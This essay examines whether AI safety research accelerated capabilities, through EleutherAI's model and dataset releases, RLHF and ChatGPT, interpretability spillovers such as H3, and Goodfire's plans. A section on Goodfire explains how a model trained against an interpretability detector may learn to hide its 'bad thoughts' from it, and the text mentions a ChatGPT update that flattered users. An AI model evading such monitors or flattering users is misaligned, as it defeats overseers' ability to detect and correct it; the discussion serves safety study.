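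EleutherAI's data was harder to replace. Black and colleagues wanted to know whether FairSeq and GPT-3 also did better on sums that appeared in their training text, but could not find out because Meta and OpenAI had not released it. The Razeghi study needed both a model and its training data, as did much of the research with Pythia, whose largest version is smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B. Researchers probably gained more from seeing how the models were made than from the models' size. EleutherAI could perhaps have provided much of this benefit with small models, but it would still have had to publish the dataset, which other developers also wanted.

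### Could others have built them anyway?

Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, on 96 specialized chips provided by CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. Many companies could have afforded the same hardware, and several had already trained far larger models, some with more than 500 billion parameters. So EleutherAI was right that it could not keep this technology from a rich company or a government.

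EleutherAI's argument was weaker when it wrote that if volunteers could build a model like GPT-3, "just about anyone can". After nineteen months, the volunteers had a model about a ninth as large, built with donated hardware, and they never built one the size of GPT-3. EleutherAI's case also required that bad actors could easily build such models for themselves but safety researchers could not. Both can be true only if the bad actors who matter are rich. The case therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a tiny group of dangerous users causes almost all the harm, and the blog post gives no data for it.

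In 2022 one person, without a government's budget, turned EleutherAI's GPT-J into GPT-4chan by training it further on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, a website notorious for racism and abuse. The resulting model produced offensive text. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, disabled access to it, but copies remained available elsewhere. OpenAI can close the account of someone who misuses GPT-3, but EleutherAI had no way to take back GPT-J.

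GPT-4chan was an ugly stunt but not a catastrophe, and its maker could have done something similar, though less fluent, with GPT-2. It fits EleutherAI's view that small actors do small harm. But it also shows that releasing a model gives a capability to people who could not have built the model themselves, which the argument from replication tends to obscure.

### Were they really behind the state of the art?

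GPT-NeoX-20B was less capable overall than the largest GPT-3 model. Black and colleagues ranked it only thirteenth in size among models of its general type. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, it scored 72 per cent and GPT-3 scored 75. The gap was wider on trivia questions, where GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26 per cent and GPT-3 scored 41. GPT-NeoX-20B did better at subtracting two-digit numbers, with 68 per cent to GPT-3's 58.

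A model can speed up AI development without being the best. GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, the second largest GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered, so a start-up could get similar quality without paying OpenAI or asking its permission. In March 2023 the company Together released OpenChatKit, a chatbot built on GPT-NeoX-20B. More companies with products mean more competition and investment, which can push the leading developers to go faster. Nobody has measured how much EleutherAI's models contributed to this, and the better models that soon followed probably contributed much more.

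Leading companies may also have learned from technical details. GPT-NeoX-20B processes two parts of each layer at the same time, where most earlier models processed one after the other. In earlier code, this change had made training 15 per cent faster. A method like that is as useful to a company training a huge model as to one training a small model.

Leahy says EleutherAI discovered at least two capability advances before anyone else and kept them secret for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. His claim is hard to check, but if it is true, EleutherAI gave up credit for an important discovery out of caution. Secrecy was difficult because the group did most of its work in public chat channels, and Phang and colleagues admit that they could not examine every conversation there as carefully as they did a major release.

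### The dataset, the code and the tests

The argument that EleutherAI was behind the frontier doesn't apply to the Pile. Black and colleagues report in a footnote that the makers of Jurassic-1 privately confirmed training it on the Pile. Jurassic-1 was a commercial model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, about as large as GPT-3 and many times larger than any model EleutherAI trained. Black and colleagues defended open release partly by arguing that rich companies and governments were the most likely to do large-scale harm with language models. But Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, is among those that Yew and Judge say trained models on the Pile.

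It is unclear how much time this saved them. Google's C4 dataset was also public and about as large, although it contained only web pages and took enormous computing power to prepare. A company with Meta's resources could have gathered medical papers, code and patents within months, so the Pile probably made more difference to smaller developers. It may also have influenced how companies chose their data. Meta trained LLaMA, a family of models it announced in February 2023, on web pages, code, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, all of which are also in the Pile. Meta may have been imitating the Pile, or it may have chosen the sources any competent team would have chosen.

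The Pile also harmed writers. It included about 100 gibibytes of books copied from a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the owners of the books had not authorized anyone to post them there, and that the writers had not consented. They listed five of the 22 sources as having neither the writers' consent nor the permission of the websites involved. They argued that American copyright law allowed such use, and that the material was already circulating so widely that they had added little harm. Because EleutherAI was open about what the Pile contained, writers could at least look up whether their work was in it, which they could not do with a company's secret dataset. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile from openly licensed text.

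The training code probably made less difference. EleutherAI built it on top of free software from Nvidia and Microsoft, and any capable engineering team could have done likewise. It seems to have mattered more to public institutions. EleutherAI's staff taught people at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs the American government's largest supercomputer, how to train language models on its machines, according to Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum. (Stella Biderman is EleutherAI's executive director.)

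EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness may be its most widely used work. The software runs a language model through a large set of tests and reports the scores, so that different groups can measure models in the same way. EleutherAI calls it the standard tool for measuring open models. Consistent measurement matters because research papers often give different scores for the same model on the same test, and nobody can track dangerous abilities without reliable measurements. But Black and colleagues used the Harness to test reading, general knowledge and arithmetic. Developers can use such tests to find the best training method at least as readily as regulators can use them to judge whether a model is safe. The Harness has probably helped both, but there is no record of how much it helped each.

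EleutherAI also reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 papers resulting from its research. A single user or an automatic program can download the same model thousands of times, and the papers cover subjects from protein structure to mathematics, so neither figure provides much evidence about safety.

### What Leahy thinks now

In 2022 Leahy and Black started Conjecture, an alignment company, and adopted almost the opposite policy. Conjecture keeps its results secret unless it decides they are safe to publish. Leahy compares this to wearing a seat belt. He thinks someone trying to make a model safer could stumble on a simple idea that makes it five times more efficient, and that nobody can take back an idea once it is public.

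*The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position*, a criticism of Conjecture, faults Leahy for going from one extreme to the other "without any substantial new evidence" and with little public explanation. The critics worry that he could change his mind again, since Conjecture's leaders can drop the secrecy policy at any time.

Leahy denies that his beliefs changed much. He says EleutherAI never wanted to release everything, only particular models for particular reasons, and the documents support him. In the blog post, the group said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That promise was easy to keep, since the volunteers never managed to train a model with more than 20 billion, but it shows that they had set a limit. EleutherAI's default, though, was to share its work unless it saw a danger, while Conjecture's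 is to withhold its work until it is satisfied that there is none. If Leahy is right that dangerous ideas can turn up without warning in ordinary safety research, that was also a reason for caution in EleutherAI's open chat channels.

He says that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", but he doesn't think it was. He accuses his critics of hindsight. He thinks everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already understood that larger models would be better, and only the alignment community had failed to notice. He disagrees strongly with other open-source groups, some of them offshoots of EleutherAI, that want to release everything.

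Leahy also claims that EleutherAI, apart from its models, helped recruit people to alignment. By his account, it attracted machine learning researchers who would never have visited a forum about AI risk, and who then found that its members took alignment seriously. Of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI, he says, four went to work on alignment. These numbers are small and Leahy is not a neutral source, but recruitment could easily matter more than any single model release, and one attempt to quantify EleutherAI's effect relies heavily on it. Members also contributed to projects that made AI more capable or more popular, including, according to EleutherAI, the image generator Stable Diffusion.

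Leahy is now better known for warning about AI than for building it. *Connor Leahy* lists the campaign group ControlAI among his organizations.

### How EleutherAI defends its record

EleutherAI, which Leahy no longer leads, still holds that a handful of companies should not decide the future of a dangerous technology alone. On its website, it presents its early releases as a response to a shortage of open models that has since eased. As other open models appeared, EleutherAI moved from building large models towards studying how models learn and how to make open ones safer. It now works on safeguards that still work after someone trains a downloaded model further, as the maker of GPT-4chan did with GPT-J. If these safeguards work, they would reduce a danger that EleutherAI's own releases helped to create, but they cannot protect copies of the old models.

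Biderman made a bolder defence to the senators in late 2023, arguing that closed models are no safer than open ones because users can easily get around the companies' safety filters and outsiders cannot examine the models underneath. She also said that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. These are good reasons to let independent researchers look inside models, but weaker reasons to give everybody a copy, since a company or a government could give access to researchers alone.

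Her statement also undercuts the earlier case for release. Black and colleagues had argued that GPT-NeoX-20B would do little to speed up capabilities. Biderman told the senators that open research is the "core innovation engine" of AI and that every large language model in the world relies on openly released work. She urged the government to spend more on open research so that the United States could keep its lead. Her audience wanted to hear about American leadership, and she may have been thinking of useful applications in science and mathematics. But if openness drives progress as strongly as she said, it also speeds up capabilities more than EleutherAI had allowed for.

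### After the companies opened their own models

EleutherAI was the main source of open models only briefly. Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks somebody leaked the parameters online. Shivanshu Purohit, who had helped build GPT-NeoX-20B, said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087* that it was the first time anyone had released nearly state-of-the-art models to the public. A Stanford team then turned one of the LLaMA models into a chatbot, Alpaca, in three hours for $600. By the time of Biderman's statement, the four largest openly released language models came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia.

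If others were going to release such models anyway, EleutherAI's counterfactual effect was to make them available sooner. GPT-J appeared in June 2021, and Meta described its FairSeq models, one of them slightly larger than GPT-J, that December. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration led by Hugging Face, released the multilingual model BLOOM, a few months after GPT-NeoX-20B. These dates suggest that EleutherAI brought forward open models of a given size by roughly six months, and those models were always well short of the best closed ones. The harm from the models themselves therefore looks small, but the benefit is smaller too, because safety researchers would otherwise have waited only about six months, although they would still have lacked the training data.

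The estimate would be too low if EleutherAI's example encouraged the other developers. EleutherAI's members contributed to BLOOM, so it was not an independent alternative, and Meta may have noticed that a group of volunteers was attracting researchers' attention. But the Chinese company Huawei described PanGu-α in April 2021, only a month after GPT-Neo, and a version with 13 billion parameters became publicly available. That left very little time for imitation, so at least one large company probably had its own reasons for opening its models.

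## An attempt to put numbers on EleutherAI's effect

Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy in 2022, tried to add up EleutherAI's harms and benefits in a comment below the published interview. He was answering a reader who suspected that Leahy had built large models mainly to raise his own status, and who doubted there had been good reason to expect EleutherAI to do more good than harm. Trazzi thought arguing about motives would not help anyone align AI, and preferred to list what the group had done and guess how much each thing mattered.

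His unit is the harm OpenAI did by publishing the GPT-3 paper. A score of −1 means that much harm, and +1 means enough good to cancel it. For each of eight items, he gave a range that he thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| What EleutherAI did | 80% range | Midpoint (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Published the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Made machine learning researchers more interested in scaling (building ever larger models) | −0.1 to −0.025 | −0.0625 |
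| Might release more models in future, using what it had already built | −1 to −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Published GPT-J | −0.4 to 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Made machine learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Led four core members to change careers and work on alignment | 0.25 to 1 | 0.625 |
| Made alignment researchers more interested in "prosaic" alignment, which works with existing AI methods | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
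| Created a community where people from both fields could talk and learn | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.575 |
| **Sum** | **−1 to 3.275** | **1.1375** |

### Adding up the ranges

Trazzi added the eight lower ends to get −1 and the eight upper ends to get 3.275, and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". He acknowledged that probability does not work this way. The sum of the lower ends is the case where all eight items turn out badly, which is normally much less likely than any one of them doing so.

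The usual correction is to assume that the errors in the eight guesses are independent and roughly normal, meaning that they follow a bell curve. Some errors then cancel others. To find half the width of the total range, one squares half the width of each separate range, adds the squares and takes the square root:

√(0.15² + 0.0375² + 0.45² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.375² + 0.2² + 0.225²) ≈ 0.84

This gives an 80 per cent range of about 0.3 to 2.0 around the midpoint total of 1.14, and only a 4 per cent chance that EleutherAI did more harm than good (arithmetic). The same guesses now seem to support a much firmer conclusion.

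But the guesses are unlikely to be independent. One person made all of them, after talking to Leahy for three hours and at length to someone who had worked on GPT-J. If those conversations made him too generous about one item, they probably made him too generous about others. All four benefits also shrink if most of the people who became interested in alignment did not go on to do useful work. Dependence can also narrow the range. If EleutherAI was more influential than he thought, he underestimated both its harms and its benefits, and the two errors partly cancel.

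| Assumption about the errors | 80% range (arithmetic) | Chance of net harm (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight are independent | 0.3 to 2.0 | 4% |
| The four benefits rise and fall together, and the other items are independent | −0.2 to 2.5 | 14% |
| All eight turn out well or badly together | −1.0 to 3.3 | 25% |

So Trazzi's original range is correct in the most extreme case, where all eight items turn out well or badly together. The range includes zero even if only the benefits move together. Even 25 per cent may be too low, because all three calculations assume that his list is complete and that his guesses do not favour EleutherAI.

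The four items with negative midpoints add up to about −0.96 and the other four to 2.1, so the total would fall to zero if the negative items were about 2.2 times as large as he guessed. That is a small error for guesses of this kind, since his own range for the harm from future releases spans a factor of ten, from 0.1 to 1.

### How much harm is one GPT-3 paper?

The choice of unit cannot change whether the total is positive, because a different unit would multiply all eight numbers by the same factor. It does affect how well anyone can guess the numbers, because nobody has established how much harm the GPT-3 paper did and Trazzi does not explain how much he had in mind.

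Using the paper as the point of comparison also favours EleutherAI. If the paper did nearly all of GPT-3's damage, as EleutherAI argued, almost anything the group did later looks small beside it. The same comparison makes the benefits look surprisingly large. At the midpoint, the four career changes cancel more than 60 per cent of the paper's harm, so anyone who thinks the paper was a disaster has to believe that four people changing jobs made up for most of it.

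Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of how models like GPT-3 spread between developers, estimates that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and the scaling research behind it, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discoveries, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. If one unit is roughly six months of acceleration, the Pile caused a month and a half of acceleration, GPT-J caused about 18 days, and the career changes caused almost four months of delay (arithmetic).

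This conversion is crude. The six months cover more than the GPT-3 paper, which makes the unit too large, but GPT-3 also attracted money and competitors, which may make it too small. Still, months are easier to argue about sensibly than fractions of a paper. For example, people can ask what four new alignment researchers would have to discover to be worth a four-month delay.

### The harms he guessed and the ones he left out

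Trazzi counted the Pile against EleutherAI because leading AI companies train models on it. A quarter of the GPT-3 paper's harm seems too high a figure for the Pile. Rethink Priorities found that data was not a serious obstacle for developers of such models, because it costs far less than computing power or skilled staff. It estimates that collecting GPT-3's raw training data cost about $660,000, and that computing power for an average project of this kind costs about 31 times as much. It still advises developers not to release large new datasets openly, because datasets, software and smaller models together make it easier for others to build a large model.

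The small penalty for spreading interest in scaling looks about right. DeepMind can hardly have learned the value of size from EleutherAI, because it had produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, three months before EleutherAI released its first language model. In the case studies, publicity about GPT-3 itself did the most to speed up other developers, followed by donated computing power and then free software for training large models. EleutherAI published such software too, but Trazzi counts it only as something that might lead to future releases.

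Those future releases are the largest harm in his estimate and make up more than half of the negative total. He thought EleutherAI seemed willing to publish more models, though perhaps more carefully. EleutherAI then released the smaller Pythia models, so this item now looks too pessimistic. Setting it to zero would raise the midpoint total to about 1.7. However, he has no separate entry for GPT-NeoX-20B, which was already public when he wrote.

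A more serious omission is Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Critics of Conjecture later argued that EleutherAI was pivotal in creating the company. They say its founder was active on EleutherAI's Discord server and recruited much of his first team there, and that the company went on to raise $100 million. Trazzi counted the community only as a benefit. If the critics are right, it also supplied people to a company that competes to build more capable AI, and the 0.575 should be lower.

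### Benefits made of interest

His four positive items are two changes in what people find interesting, a change of jobs and a place to talk, none of which is a research result. His entry for GPT-J does include research, but its midpoint is slightly negative. EleutherAI's main reason for releasing large models was that safety researchers needed them, but on his figures that benefit at best roughly offsets the harm. EleutherAI's net effect is positive in his estimate because of the people it drew into alignment.

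Interest in alignment matters only if it leads to work that produces useful results, and if the same people would not have taken up the subject soon anyway. The evidence for the first step comes mostly from Leahy. He said that several professors came to EleutherAI because of scaling and left thinking that alignment might be important. His figure for careers was four of the five core members who changed jobs. Trazzi's list gives this as four of EleutherAI's "five core people", which makes the conversion to alignment sound more complete than Leahy claimed.

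There is less evidence for the later steps. Some of the four founded Conjecture, and Trazzi credits them with bringing practical knowledge of large models. The critics who complained about Stability AI judged that all of Conjecture's published research together would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is fairly modest in machine learning. Conjecture accepted some but not all of their criticisms. The critics also saw little meaningful alignment research from EleutherAI itself under Leahy, although they agreed that its models had made valuable studies possible elsewhere. Their judgement could be too harsh, but they assessed results, which Trazzi's positive items leave out.

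He may also have counted some benefits more than once. A programmer who joins the Discord server, becomes interested in alignment and takes a job in it could appear under community, researchers' interest and career changes. If the community and the general rise in interest mattered only because they led to career changes and more work on existing methods, removing those two entries lowers the midpoint total from 1.14 to −0.04. That is probably too severe, since some people surely became interested without joining EleutherAI's core, but the positive total does depend on counting overlapping benefits separately.

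### What the estimate is good for

The total is too fragile to support a verdict on EleutherAI. The list of items is more useful, because two people who disagree can use it to find out where they differ. One may think the Pile mattered more than Trazzi allowed, while the other thinks alignment gained more from new recruits. They can then look for evidence on those two items, some of which should be easy to find. For example, they could trace what the four core members did next, or ask alignment researchers whether EleutherAI influenced their choice of career.

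Trazzi wanted to know which activities to repeat and which to avoid. His numbers favor building the community and recruiting researchers, and count against the dataset and the models, but a similar project may not be able to get the benefits of the first two without the others. Leahy believes that machine learning researchers respected EleutherAI because its members did machine learning themselves, and he says the professors came because they were interested in scaling. Without large models to build, the server might have attracted only people who already cared about alignment. In that case, some of the harms came from work that the benefits depended on.

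Nobody who replied to Trazzi offered different numbers. The reader he was answering had withdrawn the original comment about nine minutes before he posted, and basically agreed with him. Another commenter was more critical and singled out Trazzi's account of how hard it would have been to stop. Trazzi had written that by the time EleutherAI was succeeding, thousands of people were on the server and volunteers had worked for months on models they expected to publish. "Delete the server?" he had asked. He meant this as a defence of the people involved, but the commenter thought it illustrated well how humanity could stumble into a catastrophe of its own making.

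The commenter also asked whether people in AI safety might do harm by acting on their own to spread AI capabilities or to start companies that build advanced AI. Trazzi replied that Conjecture was not that kind of company, and that its founders had talked to others in the field before starting it. He did not address the momentum he had described at EleutherAI. If volunteers will not accept keeping a model private after months of work, the time to weigh the harms of release is before they start, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be or who will use it.

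## Safety research that made AI products better

Safety researchers can help other developers by giving them models and data, as EleutherAI did, or by making models easier to sell. The most disputed example of the latter is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. RLHF began as research with a safety purpose, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

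### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model can only predict what text is likely to come next. Asked a question, it may simply add more questions, as a web page might. OpenAI taught its models to answer in three steps:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score.
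3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its scores rise.

The reward model makes this affordable, because it can score far more answers than people could read. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) means the number e raised to the power x. Equal scores give a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent (arithmetic). Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

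*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this formula to video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nearly all the researchers, including Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. They were worried that an AI system might pursue the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they intended.

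Christiano and colleagues also hoped for more capable systems, writing that teaching goals which are hard to specify could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". The basic idea was not new. They cite about ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings, and describe their own contribution as making the approach work for much more complex behaviour.

Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, people preferred its answers 85 per cent of the time.

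InstructGPT was also safer in some ways. When a task required it to use only the information it had been given, it made things up in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of bias. The same training served customers and safety researchers because both wanted a model that followed instructions and made things up less often.

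### The charge over ChatGPT

Two months after its launch, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. When the post appeared that January, people in AI safety were already arguing about whether he had helped to start a commercial race.

In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued in detail that RLHF research had advanced AI capabilities. He believed RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value, and he thought these effects advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He doubted that anyone else would have done the same at the time, because Anthropic was the only other leading lab with its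 own RLHF system, and much of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that RLHF mattered much less to ChatGPT's success than had been claimed. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect, because people were impressed by how easy ChatGPT was to use and most had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He also thought other developers were bound to adopt RLHF once it became profitable. Because safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, he expected their accidental contributions to capabilities to be a small share of the total.

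He also disliked the idea of slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful, which he compared to opposing improvements to the tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. He argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be more sudden when they found out. A reader replied that it would be even better if everybody then decided not to rush.

Christiano argued that work on RLHF was beneficial because researchers must solve simple alignment problems before they can study hard ones. He had always expected RLHF to fail for systems whose work people cannot judge, but he thought few researchers would take an interest in those failures until somebody had built the simple version and shown where it failed. He hoped to use the same tools for more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate to help a person judge which is right.

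### Would imitation have done as well?

Ouyang and colleagues compared the full RLHF process with its first step alone, in which the model only imitates examples. People preferred the RLHF version about 73 per cent of the time, a clear improvement, but they still preferred the imitation model about a quarter of the time. OpenAI could also have improved the imitation model by training it on more examples, or on the best of its own answers. It used the second method for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that it sold shortly before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons of that model with text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, and thought the difference was real but modest.

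The critic pointed instead to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which was hostile to some users. One commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, the critic argued, the best alternative to RLHF produced something no company could sell. Average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a large company cares a great deal about that. But another participant noticed that Sydney often repeated itself, while older models trained without RLHF did not, and concluded that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney is weak evidence either way, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had made it.

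### Days, weeks or months

In what he called a wild guess, Christiano put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and thought he had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Christiano's disagreement with the critic was smaller than it first seemed. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which he put at between $200 billion and $500 billion for 2023. An extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have had such an effect. He thought the extra investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by one to four weeks allowing for ChatGPT's other effects.

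The critic estimated that ChatGPT accelerated AI by eight to 16 weeks. He thought this money would do three to five times as much harm as the average dollar invested in AI, because more of it would go towards building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF accelerated AI by at least four to eight weeks, unless somebody else would soon have done the same. This estimate does not include his greatest worry, which was that large and less careful companies had joined the race and would make regulation harder.

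A different objection to Christiano's reasoning was that his work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner. He argued that early RLHF gave safety researchers a head start on harder problems when it had little commercial value, and that companies would have developed it themselves by the time it was worth a lot.

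That answer assumes researchers used the head start well. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well even with models as good as GPT-3, and only seemed to start working later. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about the size of OpenAI's Curie, and said he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that safety researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF, and meanwhile studied problems that small models were good enough for. This argument reduces the benefit of the work but does not add to its harm, and he still thought the work had been worth doing.

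OpenAI and DeepMind, which build advanced AI themselves, did most of this work. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when the 2017 paper appeared and created its for-profit company only in 2019, so some of the early work on RLHF came from a nonprofit. The case also matters for judging separate safety organizations, because they too try to make models more truthful and obedient, and any company can use what they publish. OpenAI's alignment team at least belonged to the same organization as the people who decided what to release, while an outside group has even less control over what companies do with its methods. People also move between AI companies and safety organizations. By 2022, for example, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

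### From induction heads to Hungry Hungry Hippos

Interpretability research tries to find out how a model works inside, whereas RLHF changes how it behaves. Knowing how a model works could, for example, let people check whether it is deceiving them. Engineers who understand a machine can often improve it, and in at least one case they used interpretability research to design a new kind of language model.

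Researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads, small parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If a story has mentioned Harry Potter, an induction head helps the model continue "Harry" with "Potter". They argued that this ability accounts for most of what a transformer learns from the text in front of it.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) describes an effort to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. A state space model keeps a running summary instead, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. But state space models were worse than transformers at language, and the researchers used two artificial tasks to find out why. The induction head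 task required a model to recall what followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. Associative recall required it to remember several pairs of items and complete one of them.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 36% | 86% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 7% | 78% | 24.0 |
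| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The older models could not reliably remember a particular item or compare items far apart, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. H3 predicted the next word almost as well as the transformer, and a model combining H3 with two ordinary transformer layers did slightly better than the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). The researchers then trained larger combined models on EleutherAI's Pile, and these generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

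This is a clear capability spillover, because the researchers based their design on a diagnosis they took from interpretability. They also wrote a faster algorithm for running state space models on existing chips, which was unrelated to induction heads. They cite a different source for associative recall, so they might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper.

*Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3, predicted that the design would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because it was unlikely to become the best available. But after reading the H3 paper, the post's author took the danger of capability spillovers more seriously and considered whether researchers should keep most good interpretability work private. The paper on Hyena, a design that built on H3, also credited the research on induction heads.

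One commenter on the post knew of several capability advances that their inventors credited to interpretability, but none that had lasted as models grew. Simpler designs with more computing power usually outperform models with structure that engineers built in by hand. The commenter was judging the field as of around 2023, though, and a design that looked marginal then could still lead to important ones. Even if such spillovers are rare, one lasting advance could outweigh many failed ones.

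Another commenter thought interpretability was "net-bad". Its discoveries can serve capabilities or alignment, and he expected capabilities to gain more because capabilities work is easier and more people do it. He knew of only one new alignment method that had come out of interpretability, though others replied with a few more. He wanted researchers to concentrate on what models value rather than on how they work in general. A defender of the general studies answered that researchers do them because fully understanding models would help with unforeseen dangers. It is also hard to argue that interpretability is too weak to help safety but strong enough to speed up capabilities.

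### Goodfire

Goodfire, a company backed by venture capital, wants to use interpretability during training. Its *Intentional design* describes dividing a model into parts that people can understand, predicting what the model would learn from each piece of training data, and intervening to change what it learns. Goodfire says it also aims to find faults before release. Its *On optimism for interpretability* gives the example of a ChatGPT update that flattered users. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was "off", but they had no good tool for finding the cause.

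Two cofounders of Apollo Research, a safety organization, have joined the company. Longterm Wiki identifies one as Lee Sharkey and credits him with pioneering the use of sparse autoencoders, which separate a language model's internal activity into recognizable features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out the field's unsolved questions in January 2025, while he was still at Apollo. The other coauthors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities, and nonprofits including EleutherAI and METR, so methods and people were already moving easily between companies and safety organizations.

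Critics make two complaints about Goodfire. One is about capabilities, and the other is that training a model against an interpretability tool ruins the tool. Suppose a detector finds "bad thoughts" inside a model and the training punishes them. The model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses, leaving the developer with a dangerous model that the detector doesn't flag. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* explains this objection to what people in AI safety call "the most forbidden technique". Some critics would therefore use interpretability only for testing models, not for training them.

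Goodfire acknowledges that a model will eventually find a new way to express a concept if it is repeatedly trained against a fixed detector. Goodfire's own method splits each training update into meaningful components and chooses which to apply. One participant in the discussion considered this a real structural difference but did not know whether it would prevent the problem.

Critics argue that better control over what a model learns could make training more effective for any purpose, including building more powerful systems. One critic could not see how investors expected to profit unless Goodfire sold its methods to the leading AI companies, since most of the money is there. But he gave some weight to an assurance that the techniques were not meant for training the most advanced models. Commenters on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* disagreed about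 what Goodfire planned. One who had talked to the company thought its main business was elsewhere and mentioned its clients for scientific work.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends this kind of research. Its author finds it odd to single out Goodfire, since he has worked on it too, as have researchers at the nonprofit FAR and in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The post leaves open whether anyone should use such methods on the most advanced models, but argues that refusing to find out would be a mistake. That is a good argument for experiments on small models, though a weaker one for a company like Goodfire, whose investors will want customers whatever the experiments show.

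So far the evidence against Goodfire consists mostly of its stated ambitions and guesses about its business. If its methods turn out to speed up the leading companies, Apollo's earlier research will have contributed something to that through Sharkey's expertise. His job change does not by itself make Apollo's research harmful.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, looked for overlap between safety and capabilities test scores in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to know whether a high score on a safety benchmark (a standard test) shows anything beyond a model's general capability.

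They began with the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weights, PC₁, that make the weighted totals differ as much as possible between models. A model's capability score is its total under those weights:

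capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

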